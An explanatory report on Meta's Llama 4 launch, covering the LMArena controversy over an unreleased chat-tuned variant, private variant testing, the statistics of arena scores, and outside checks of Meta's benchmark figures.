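# Meta after Llama 4: the benchmark controversy, the superintelligence reorganization and the safety framework

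## What was Meta trying to catch up with in early 2025?

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began releasing a family of large language models called Llama in 2023. On April 5, 2025, it released two models from the fourth generation, Llama 4, and advertised one of them with a leaderboard score that belonged to a different, unreleased version. Over the next year it bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, and built a new AI organization, offering researchers very large pay packages to join. In April 2026 it rewrote its policy on the risks of its most advanced models.

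A common worry in AI governance is that a developer that falls behind will take more risks with honesty or safety to get back to the front. Meta looks like a natural case to examine, but it had very nearly caught up in the summer of 2024, so it isn't obvious whom it was behind in early 2025, or at what.

### Why Meta gave Llama away

Meta introduced the first Llama cautiously in February 2023. Three months earlier, its researchers had put Galactica, a chatbot meant to help scientists, online, then shut it down after three days of criticism because it invented papers and recommended eating crushed glass. Meta made researchers apply for access to Llama and offered no commercial license, but the full model leaked within weeks. According to Goldman (2024), *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. They debated in weekly calls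 whether to release its successor freely, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, decided to do so. Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, free for research and commercial use.

Llama 2 and its successors are open-weight models, meaning that anyone may download, run and modify their weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns input into output. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models. Meta prefers the term "open source," and the Open Source Initiative, which coined the term, complained in October 2024 that Meta was confusing people. Meta does not share Llama's training data, and its license restricts use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

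In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg explained why Meta would spend billions of dollars on a model and then give it away. He wrote that Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so free release costs it little, and that it never again wanted to depend on a competitor's closed platform. In the smartphone era, Meta had to follow app-store rules set by Apple and Google. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, who ran its research lab, argued that outside developers would improve the models faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone. In 2023 many people saw Meta as lagging badly in generative AI, and openness was a way of catching up.

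Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that the policy was "hard to justify" on purely economic grounds. In return, Meta mostly gained influence. According to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026), Llama gave the company a say in the wider AI ecosystem while rivals took more of the revenue. By November 2024, people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, estimated that over 90% of the open models then in use were derivatives of Llama. Meta therefore had a lot at stake in Llama being the best free model, even if it was never quite the best overall.

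### How close Llama 3 came

Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Llama 3 scored 51.1%, compared with 41.4% for GPT-4, 53.6% for GPT-4o and 59.4% for Claude. On the MATH benchmark it scored 73.8%, ahead of Claude and a little behind GPT-4o. Meta described the model as "close to matching the state-of-the-art," which is a fair and rather modest reading of those scores.

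The comparison soon went out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning models did especially well at mathematics, science and programming, and Llama 3 had no counterpart. Even on older kinds of test, the gap was wider when the test was harder. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, lists Llama 3.3 (Meta's last release before Llama 4) at 88.4% on HumanEval, a long-used programming test, within about five points of the leaders. On CodeMMLU, which requires more reasoning about code, it scored 43.9%, against roughly 62% for both o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

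### DeepSeek

The bigger setback for Meta came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, both with open weights.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. The model has to store all of its parameters but uses only a fraction of them, called active parameters, on each token, so it takes less computation to train and run than a "dense" model of the same size.

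In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek gave the model 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. That figure is a notional rental price, $2 an hour, for the chip time of one training run. It leaves out salaries, buildings and earlier experiments, so it was never the price of building a DeepSeek. The comparison with Meta is striking all the same. A standard rule of thumb puts the arithmetic in a training run at six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

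$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

For the largest Llama 3, Meta reported $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. By this estimate DeepSeek used about a twelfth as much computation.

R1 then brought reasoning to open-weight models. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek started from V3 and rewarded the model for correctly solving problems whose answers a program could check. Later training made its writing more readable. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the model matched o1 in mathematics, though o1 did better on one of two practical coding benchmarks. Because anyone could download R1, developers who had picked Llama as the strongest model they could run themselves no longer had that reason to use it. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, call the loss of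 the open-weight lead to DeepSeek Meta's "real wake-up call."

What happened inside the company is known only through press reports, mostly from unnamed sources. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers*, relayed a report by the technology outlet The Information, in which Meta employees described four "war rooms." Two were to work out how DeepSeek had cut its costs, one was to find out what data it had used, and the fourth was to consider restructuring Llama along DeepSeek's lines. Mathew Oldham, a director of AI infrastructure at Meta, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might outperform even the next Llama. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company regularly evaluates all competing models and looked forward to extending Llama's lead in open-source AI with Llama 4. In the same few days, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would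 spend up to $65 billion on AI projects in the coming year.

The fourth war room's question seems to have affected the design of Llama 4. Meta had made Llama 3 a dense model because it thought the simpler design would train more stably. A July 2025 CNBC story, quoted in Siegler's *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, reported that R1 had caught Meta off guard and led it to reconsider Llama 4's architecture. Some staff in GenAI, the Meta division that built Llama 4, wanted to stay with a dense model, but Meta chose mixture-of-experts, partly because of DeepSeek's example and partly in the hope of overtaking OpenAI.

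If CNBC's sources had the timing right, this was a late change. Goldman had described Llama 4 as already in training in November 2024, and it launched less than three months after R1. But Meta may have been developing both designs at the same time, so this conclusion is tentative.

On April 4, 2025, the day before Llama 4 launched, The Information reported that Meta had delayed it at least twice. Its two unnamed sources said one reason was weak benchmark results, particularly in reasoning and mathematics, where o1 and R1 were strongest. They also said Meta worried that the model was worse than OpenAI's at humanlike voice conversation.

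### What Meta announced on April 5

The launch announcement, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), covered three mixture-of-experts models. Developers could download Scout and Maverick the same day. Behemoth, by far the largest, was still in training, and Meta had used it as a "teacher" whose outputs helped train Maverick. The context length in the table is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The figure for Maverick comes from *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

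| Model | Active parameters | Experts | Total parameters | Context length | Status at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 16 | 109 billion | 10 million tokens | Released |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 128 | 400 billion | 1 million tokens | Released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | 16 | Nearly 2 trillion | Not given | Preview only |

Meta said Maverick beat GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks and roughly equaled the latest DeepSeek V3 in reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters. It said Scout could fit on a single Nvidia H100 chip when compressed and had an "industry-leading" context length. It also said Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests.

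Meta's headline claims compared Llama 4 with GPT-4o, which had already been in its comparison for Llama 3 nine months earlier, although OpenAI had updated it since. The claims didn't mention o1 or R1, and Meta described Behemoth as state of the art among "non-reasoning models." That wording was accurate, but according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, the early Behemoth fell behind o1, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on multiple benchmarks. Meta's strongest model, which nobody outside the company could yet use, had not closed the gap in reasoning. By mid-May, Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough, and its expected release had moved to the fall or later, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025).

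Early outside tests of the two released models were mixed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 points on its combined index, later 50, against 53 for DeepSeek's March update of V3, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). That is respectable for a model with so few active parameters. The long-context results were much worse. Fiction.live, a storytelling site, tests whether a model can keep track of who knows what, and when, in a long narrative. At 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Meta's evidence for the 10-million-token figure came largely from retrieval tests, in which a model has to find one planted item in a long text, and Meta had trained Scout on sequences of only 256,000 tokens. Scout may well have been able to find a sentence in a very long document but unable to understand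 a much shorter one. Faulty early installations, which Meta blamed for uneven quality in the first days, may also have lowered some scores.

### The leaderboard everyone watched

The paragraph about Maverick ended with the claim that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. Meta did not release this experimental variant, which was tuned for chat and differed from the Maverick that developers could download.

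LMArena, known for most of its early life as Chatbot Arena, is a public website that ranks chat models by popular vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt and sees two answers side by side, from "Model A" and "Model B." The visitor votes for A, for B, for a tie, or for "both are bad," and only then learns which models wrote them. The site uses many such votes to compute an Arena score for each model, which works much like a chess rating. The larger the gap between two models' scores, the larger the share of contests the higher-rated one should win. Visitors bring their own questions, so developers have no answer key to train on, but the votes reflect which answers people like, not necessarily which are correct.

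Researchers at Berkeley started the site in April 2023. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having become, within two years, the de facto standard for comparing generative models, with enormous influence over the press and the industry. In a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2024) reposted as *A New Service Ranks AI Systems By Forcing Their Bots To Compete*, Miles Kruppa wrote that any perceived advantage could help a company win customers and recruit talent, and that executives followed the site the way traders watch markets. Google and OpenAI had traded first place within days that November. Joseph Spisak, a product director at Meta, said that everyone was after the top spot. The two students who ran the site told Kruppa that they were not considering turning it into a business. They later did, and the company was valued at $1.7 billion in a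 funding round (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*).

In April 2025, a high leaderboard ranking could show customers, recruits and investors at a glance that Meta's open-weight Llama was back among the leading models, regardless of its scores on reasoning benchmarks.

### Catching up and cutting corners

Catch-up behavior is whatever a developer does to regain ground after falling behind its rivals. A developer may spend and reorganize by buying chips, hiring researchers, adopting a rival's architecture or replacing its managers. It may overstate its results, so that outsiders think it has closed more of the gap than it has. Or it may weaken its safety work, for instance by testing less or loosening its conditions for releasing a model. Only the last two count as corner-cutting. Spending can be wasteful and reorganizations can make employees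 miserable, but neither in itself misleads the public or endangers it.

Judging whether safety work has weakened requires a record of what the developer promised. In a frontier safety policy, a developer of highly capable models commits to testing them for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, and sets out what it will do if a model proves too dangerous. Meta published its policy, the Frontier AI Framework, two months before it released Llama 4.

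By these definitions, the war rooms, the $65 billion and the switch to mixture-of-experts were catch-up behavior, not corner-cutting. The reported delays are some evidence against corner-cutting, since Meta apparently held Llama 4 back while it was losing ground. But The Information's sources attributed the delays to the model's performance, not its safety.

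## How did Llama 4 reach second place on LMArena?

Of everything Meta announced on April 5, 2025, the Arena score looks the most overstated. Maverick quickly took second place on LMArena, above GPT-4o and just below Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), this seemed to make Llama 4 a serious challenger to the best closed models. The score of 1417 came from real votes by LMArena visitors, but they had voted for an experimental variant that wrote quite differently from the Maverick that developers could download.

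### From the launch to 32nd place

Meta disclosed that there were two models, but the disclosure was easy to miss. Meta mentioned the "experimental chat version" only at the end of a sentence praising Maverick's ratio of performance to cost. Fine print elsewhere in its materials described that version as "optimized for conversationality," as the news site TechCrunch first reported. The announcement gave no Arena score for the released Maverick and did not explain how the two models differed. Meta also called Maverick its "product workhorse" for chat, so a hurried reader could easily have assumed that the score was for the released model.

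Llama 4 came out on a Saturday, and people began testing it at once. The Decoder reported that several of them said the model they had downloaded did not perform like the one on LMArena, even with the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that Meta recommended. Nathan Lambert found the explanation in the wording of Meta's announcement, which showed that the arena model was a different one that Meta had not released. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a post in his newsletter, he called the arena results "fake" and the decision not to release the model a slight to Meta's community. "Fake" goes too far, since the model existed and people did prefer its answers, but his second complaint is harder to dismiss. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that second place had impressed him and that he regretted not reading the small print. He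 said the score was "completely worthless" to him because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

On April 7, LMArena responded on X in a statement reproduced on Willison's blog (Willison, 2025). It wrote that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers," and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had tuned its leaderboard entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 battles, promised to add the released Maverick to the site, and said it was updating its policies.

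Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one, a chat-optimized version, "also performs well on LMArena." This did not answer the complaint that Meta had advertised one model's score while releasing another. In a post on X that The Verge also quoted, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, denied a separate rumor that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test questions.

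By Friday, April 11, the released Maverick had its own ranking, 32nd place. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* noted that most of the models above it had been around for some time. The Decoder reported the same rank but cautioned that the differences in score were small, which means a modest change can move a model many places.

### What the voters were reading

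Outsiders could read the winning answers in the published battles. According to an April 9 update by The Decoder, the experimental variant wrote longer answers than the released model, used more formatting and included emoticons throughout. Readers whose comments Zvi Mowshowitz collected in his newsletter noticed other habits, such as opening an answer by praising the user.

This would work on LMArena because visitors often don't know the answer to the question they type in. Checking two long replies for errors takes effort, while warmth and a tidy layout are visible at once. Some votes may also have reflected a real preference for a chattier assistant. But that preference matters little to a developer choosing a model to summarize contracts or write code, and the model developers could download wasn't the one visitors had voted on.

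### From votes to scores

LMArena computes its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that dates from 1952. It gives each model $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$, and the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

The site estimates each model's strength from all the votes. This is better than ranking models by the share of battles they win, which would overrate models that face weak opponents. The site can also compare two models that have never met, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them.

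Arena scores put these strengths on a logarithmic scale. If $\pi_i = 10^{s_i/400}$, where $s_i$ is the score up to a constant, then for a gap of $d$ points the higher-rated model should win with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

| Gap in Arena score | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 20 points | 53% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
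| 200 points | 76% |

The experimental Maverick's score of 1417 is meaningful only relative to other models' scores. The released Maverick's rank of 32nd doesn't establish the gap between the two versions, but the formula gives the expected win rate for any score it might have had. Had the released model scored 1300, the gap would have been 117 points, and the experimental variant would have been expected to win 66% of their battles. At 1250, the gap would have been 167 points and the expected win rate 72%. In both cases voters would still have preferred the released model roughly three times in ten. A drop of thirty places can come from a preference that shows up in about two votes out of three, and doesn't have to mean that one model is good and the other bad.

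### Style control

LMSYS, the research group that developed LMArena with a Berkeley laboratory, had worried about the effect of style on the rankings well before Llama 4. In August 2024 it asked in *Does style matter?* (2024) why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience of using it would suggest. The group responded with style control, which estimates how much of a model's score comes from the look of its answers.

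Arena, as the site's operators now call it, explains the method as an addition to the Bradley–Terry calculation. The first version used four measurements of each answer: its length, and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. With these collected in $x$, the model for a battle between A and B becomes

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \frac{\ln 10}{400}(s_A - s_B) + \beta \cdot (x_A - x_B)$$

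The calculation estimates the scores $s$ and the style effects $\beta$ together from all the votes. Suppose that, across the site, a certain amount of extra length and formatting is worth 40 points to a typical model. A model that wins only because it always adds that much loses those 40 points from its controlled score. In effect, the new ranking predicts which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

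The original four measurements did not cover emojis or compliments. A later LMArena post, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added a count of emojis and used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. One of its examples of a very negative tone was a reply to the question of when Egypt was transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge. The reply correctly said that this had never happened and that the question was nonsense, but a voter might have preferred something friendlier. After controlling for style, tone and emojis together, the experimental variant and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7 rose noticeably.

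This is good evidence that some of the variant's score came from presentation. It can't establish exactly how much, because if thorough answers are usually longer, controlling for length also removes some credit for thoroughness. Style effects also don't always carry over from one kind of task to another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores by default on its search leaderboard while its staff studied how style worked there.

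Style control also does not solve Meta's larger problem. Even a perfectly corrected score would have been for an experimental variant that developers could not get.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* raised the question of how Meta had arrived at this variant. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI developer that competes on LMArena. The paper discloses that the study began after Cohere staff complained to the organizers in November 2024 that one of Cohere's models was appearing in too few battles. During those discussions, the staff learned that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model at once.

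Singh and colleagues collected records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They identified the private models using a much smaller sample of about 5,800 battles, crawled from the site between January and March 2025, and the models' answers about their own identity. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, all in March, just before Llama 4 came out. Google had 10, the startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Another 16 Meta variants on the site's leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43.

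Models sometimes get their own origins wrong, so the count of 27 could be off by a few. But LMArena did not list it among the errors it found in the paper. It told 404 Media, in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, that it had "helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4," as it had helped many other developers. At NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, Singh and colleagues kept the figure in their abstract but attributed it to "one provider."

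Testing 27 versions is a problem if the developer can pick the best score and discard the rest. Every Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it contains some luck. Imagine 27 variants that are all equally good, each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 10 points. For 27 draws from a normal distribution, the largest lies on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean:

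$$E[\text{best score}] - \text{true score} \approx 2.0 \times 10 = 20 \text{ points}$$

So the winner should look about 20 points better than it is. A 20-point advantage corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

When a model plays opponents of about its own strength whose scores are already well known, the error in its score is roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes. That is about 10 points after 1,200 votes and about 8 after 2,000. With 2,000 votes per variant, choosing the best of 27 equally strong variants would add about 16 points to the score.

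Singh and colleagues found larger gains in their simulation. For a family of variants with an average score of 1200, testing 20 of them raised the expected best score by about 50 points. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 variants. The two figures are inconsistent, and neither measures what happened on the real site.

They also ran a real test in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Then they submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097 with nine models between them. The second comparison is closer to what a developer would do. But each test had only two versions, and the margins of error overlapped in both.

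### LMArena's rebuttal

Arena published a detailed reply, mainly objecting on statistical grounds that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores behind the simulated boost. This narrow point is correct. The expected maximum grows in proportion to the spread, so changing the spread can produce almost any boost. By Arena's own analysis, choosing among 50 tests after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the advantage shrinks toward zero as new votes come in. That implies a spread of about 5 points, whereas the paper's figure of 50 points from 20 variants implies about 27.

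In its reply, LMArena pointed to the overlapping margins of error for the identical copies and called the 17-point difference statistical noise. Singh and colleagues would presumably agree, since a developer exploits that noise by publishing only the better of two scores. The two sides disagree about whether the resulting advantage lasts. LMArena is right that it fades if the site keeps collecting votes on the chosen model, but it lasts through launch week, when reporters and customers are looking.

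Fresh votes will not remove real differences between variants. If Meta tried 27 styles of answer and voters really preferred one, that variant would keep its lead. LMArena considers testing variants a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, which the public then gets to use. Singh and colleagues reply that the best model on LMArena may not be the best elsewhere.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested the effect of training on arena data by fine-tuning a small Cohere model on three mixtures of data, of which 0%, 30% and 70% came from the arena. The model's win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, its score went from 66.5% to 64.4% and then 65.9%. Training on arena data made the model much better at arena questions and, if anything, slightly worse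 on MMLU. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so a gain on it is not a gain in Arena score. That is a fair reason not to apply the paper's headline figure, a 112% improvement, to the leaderboard, but it doesn't explain why the model improved on ArenaHard and not on MMLU.

Private testing gives a developer some of this data as well as a score. Under the site's 2024 policy, a developer could receive a sample of up to 20% of the votes on an unreleased model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers also sees every prompt the model receives. Some prompts recur, and Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025.

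Part of the dispute was about fairness between developers. The paper describes private testing as a privilege for a few preferred companies. LMArena answered that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that since January 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine models before release, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also objected to a claim that open-source models received only 8.8% of the attention, saying that open models as a whole made up 40.9%. These figures differ mostly because of definitions. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% of the data and count open-weight models such as Llama separately, at 29.7%.

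In their first, shorter response, LMArena's operators said their policy stopped developers from reporting only their highest test score, because the site published a score only for the model a developer released. Willison was disappointed, since a developer could still test dozens of models and release only the one with the highest score. Meta's case was stranger, because the model with the published score was not the one it released.

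The Maverick variant that scored 1417 was probably among the 27 that Meta tested privately, since its name contains the date March 26. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they could not tell whether Meta chose it because it scored highest. Choosing the highest scorer might have added 15 or 20 points through luck alone. If the two versions of Maverick were 100 points or more apart, most of the gap must have come from how Meta tuned the variant, possibly with help from what it had learned in the private tests.

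### Did Meta break the rules?

Meta apparently did not break an explicit LMArena rule. The Verge reached that conclusion, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, despite its headline, agrees that the site had not specifically forbidden customized versions.

Under the policy that LMSYS (2024) had last updated in May 2024, a model could go on the leaderboard if it was publicly released, meaning it had open weights, a public API or a public service. An unreleased model could take part only under an anonymous label, and the organizers would share the result privately with its developer and then remove the model from the site. The policy did not address special versions of released models or prohibit developers from advertising private results.

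Under a literal reading of those rules, the experimental variant belonged on the second route. Meta had not released its weights, and Willison found no way to use it. Yet it appeared by name in second place on the public leaderboard. Only LMArena could list it there, so the site shares the blame. The listing also seems inconsistent with LMArena's statement, in its reply to Singh and colleagues, that it had always published results only for publicly available models.

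Meta is responsible for advertising Maverick with a score that the released version had not achieved, and for a brief disclosure that did not tell developers what they needed to know. By the definitions used earlier, Meta overstated a result, which is a form of corner-cutting even if no rule forbade it. The public record doesn't show who at Meta made this decision or whether they meant to mislead anyone.

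### LMArena's rules in 2026

LMArena changed its policy in stages. The mid-2025 version, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, openly allowed developers to test multiple variants before release. In it, LMArena also committed to keeping a public list of retired models and, from July 1, to sharing all the votes behind the leaderboard so that others could reproduce it.

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena had promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. It adopted a stricter rule on September 18, 2025: any model tested anonymously before its release now carries a "preliminary" tag until enough new votes have come in. This addresses the luck in the 27-variant example, at least for readers who notice the tag.

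Arena addressed the mismatch between the two Mavericks with a different rule. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, lets a developer list a model shortly before its public release only if the developer publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks and confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. The version in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these conditions and also requires public access to be global. Under either version, Meta could not have listed the experimental variant without also releasing it.

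Developers may still test as many private variants as the site can handle, and they don't have to publish the scores of the ones they drop. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time, and permanent publication of every result.

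## Were Llama 4's published results manipulated?

Meta advertised Maverick with an Arena score from a different version than the one it released, and neither Meta nor LMArena disputes this. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, compared the two versions' answers and wrote on X that they "aren't close" (post reproduced in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*).

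Critics also made more serious allegations about the rest of Meta's results. They said Meta had used different models for different benchmarks and trained Llama 4 on the test questions, and that outsiders could not reproduce its figures. The evidence for these allegations is much weaker. Outsiders who re-ran six standard benchmarks on the released Maverick got scores close to Meta's, and the test-set allegation originated in one anonymous post.

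### What LeCun said

The best-known accusation came from inside Meta. Yann LeCun, who was leaving as chief AI scientist, told Melissa Heikkilä of the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit." Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* dates the interview to January 2, 2026. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as adding that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results." The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* paraphrases the same remark. LeCun also said that Zuckerberg was upset and lost confidence in everyone involved.

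The interview was one departing executive's account, but Slashdot's headline said LeCun had confirmed the manipulation, which makes it sound like a confession by Meta. Neither Slashdot nor The Decoder reported any response from the company.

LeCun is a useful witness because he was speaking on the record and was senior enough to hear what had gone wrong. But he did not lead the Llama 4 team, and he has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he probably learned about the benchmarks from colleagues. Landymore, in *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*, suggests that Llama 4 failed because Zuckerberg put pressure on LeCun's unit, but it was the GenAI organization that built the model. In the passage Landymore quotes, LeCun complains that "they" ignored his researchers' ideas in favor of safe and proven ones.

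LeCun also had reasons to judge Llama 4 harshly. He considers large language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, and Meta was betting heavily on them. He had recently begun reporting to Alexandr Wang, whom he called inexperienced. His new company, which Landymore reports was seeking a $3 billion valuation, is developing a rival approach. These are good reasons to look for other evidence, though they don't mean he was wrong about the benchmarks.

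It's also unclear how much he was alleging. In the quoted remarks he didn't name any benchmarks or models. He may only have meant that Meta used the experimental variant on LMArena and the released Maverick for everything else. That would fit his words, including "a little bit," and that practice had been public knowledge for nine months. Or he may have meant that Meta had several versions of Llama 4 and reported whichever did best on each test. That would be a new and much more damaging claim, and outsiders can partly check it because Llama 4's weights are public.

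### Could outsiders reproduce Meta's figures?

Meta published most of its results in a model card, a document that describes a model's training and test scores. If it had produced those scores with special versions of the models, the versions that people downloaded should score lower on the same tests.

The table compares the scores Meta reported with the testing firm Vals AI's later results for the released models, published in *Llama 4 Maverick 17B 128E Instruct FP8* and *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct FP8*. GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of the GPQA science test. MMLU-Pro covers general knowledge, MMMU has college-level questions about images, MGSM has school mathematics problems in several languages, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. All scores are percentages.

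| Benchmark | Maverick, Meta | Maverick, Vals AI | Scout, Meta | Scout, Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 69.8 | 67.7 | 57.2 | 44.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.3 | 69.6 |
| MMMU | 73.4 | 72.6 | 69.4 | 66.5 |
| MGSM | 92.3 | 92.5 | 90.6 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 43.4 | 43.1 | 32.8 | 36.7 |

Meta's and Vals AI's scores for Maverick agree very well, differing by at most 2.1 points, and Vals AI's MGSM score is slightly higher than Meta's. The LiveCodeBench scores may not be fully comparable, because the benchmark's organizers keep adding problems and the two tests may have used different sets.

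Epoch AI, a research institute, also tested Maverick on GPQA Diamond, in a study of one leading model from each of eight developers. It measured 67%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. Meta's figure is one standard error higher, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 32% of the time if there were no real difference. Meta's figure exceeded Epoch AI's measurement by more than any other developer's did, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference for any of the eight.

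The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, did a third check. They got between 80.2% and 80.4% on MMLU-Pro, compared with Meta's 80.5%. They got 89.3% or 89.4% on ChartQA, which asks questions about charts, compared with Meta's 90%. This check was less independent than the others because Meta engineers helped with the accuracy evaluation.

These results are strong evidence against the more damaging reading of LeCun's remark, at least for Maverick. The released model scores almost as well as Meta reported on these six benchmarks, so Meta could not have gained much by using special versions for them. LeCun could still have been right about other benchmarks. The outside testers did not report re-running some of the tests on the model card, such as MathVista, and nobody outside Meta could check the scores Meta announced for the unreleased Behemoth.

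### Why did Scout fall short?

Scout is a harder case. Vals AI's result on GPQA Diamond was 12.8 points below Meta's, and luck is unlikely to explain that. The test has 198 questions, so a model that gets about 57% of them right has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.572 \times 0.428}{198}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. The gap is more than three times as large.

But the way a tester scores answers can greatly affect a model's score. On a multiple-choice test, a program usually has to find the chosen letter in the model's reply. If it doesn't recognize the wording, it marks a correct answer as wrong. The Decoder reported that this had happened to Llama 4 at Artificial Analysis, which at first did not accept answers in the form "The best answer is A." After Artificial Analysis began accepting them, Scout rose from 36 to 43 points on its combined index, while Maverick gained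 one point.

According to Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and fine-tuning models, Meta's own procedure for testing Llama 3 on MMLU had added the phrase "The best answer is" to each question. Artificial Analysis's correction mainly affected GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the two tests on which Scout fell furthest short at Vals AI. Vals AI may have had the same problem, but that is only a guess.

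Faulty software was another cause of low scores. A model's weights need a separate program to carry out the calculations, and a small mistake in that program may make the model perform worse without stopping it from working. Meta ran Llama 4 on its own internal software, while most outsiders used vLLM or similar programs, whose developers had to add support for the new architecture.

On April 7, in a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle acknowledged "reports of mixed quality across different services." He explained that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready and that outside services would need several days to get them working properly.

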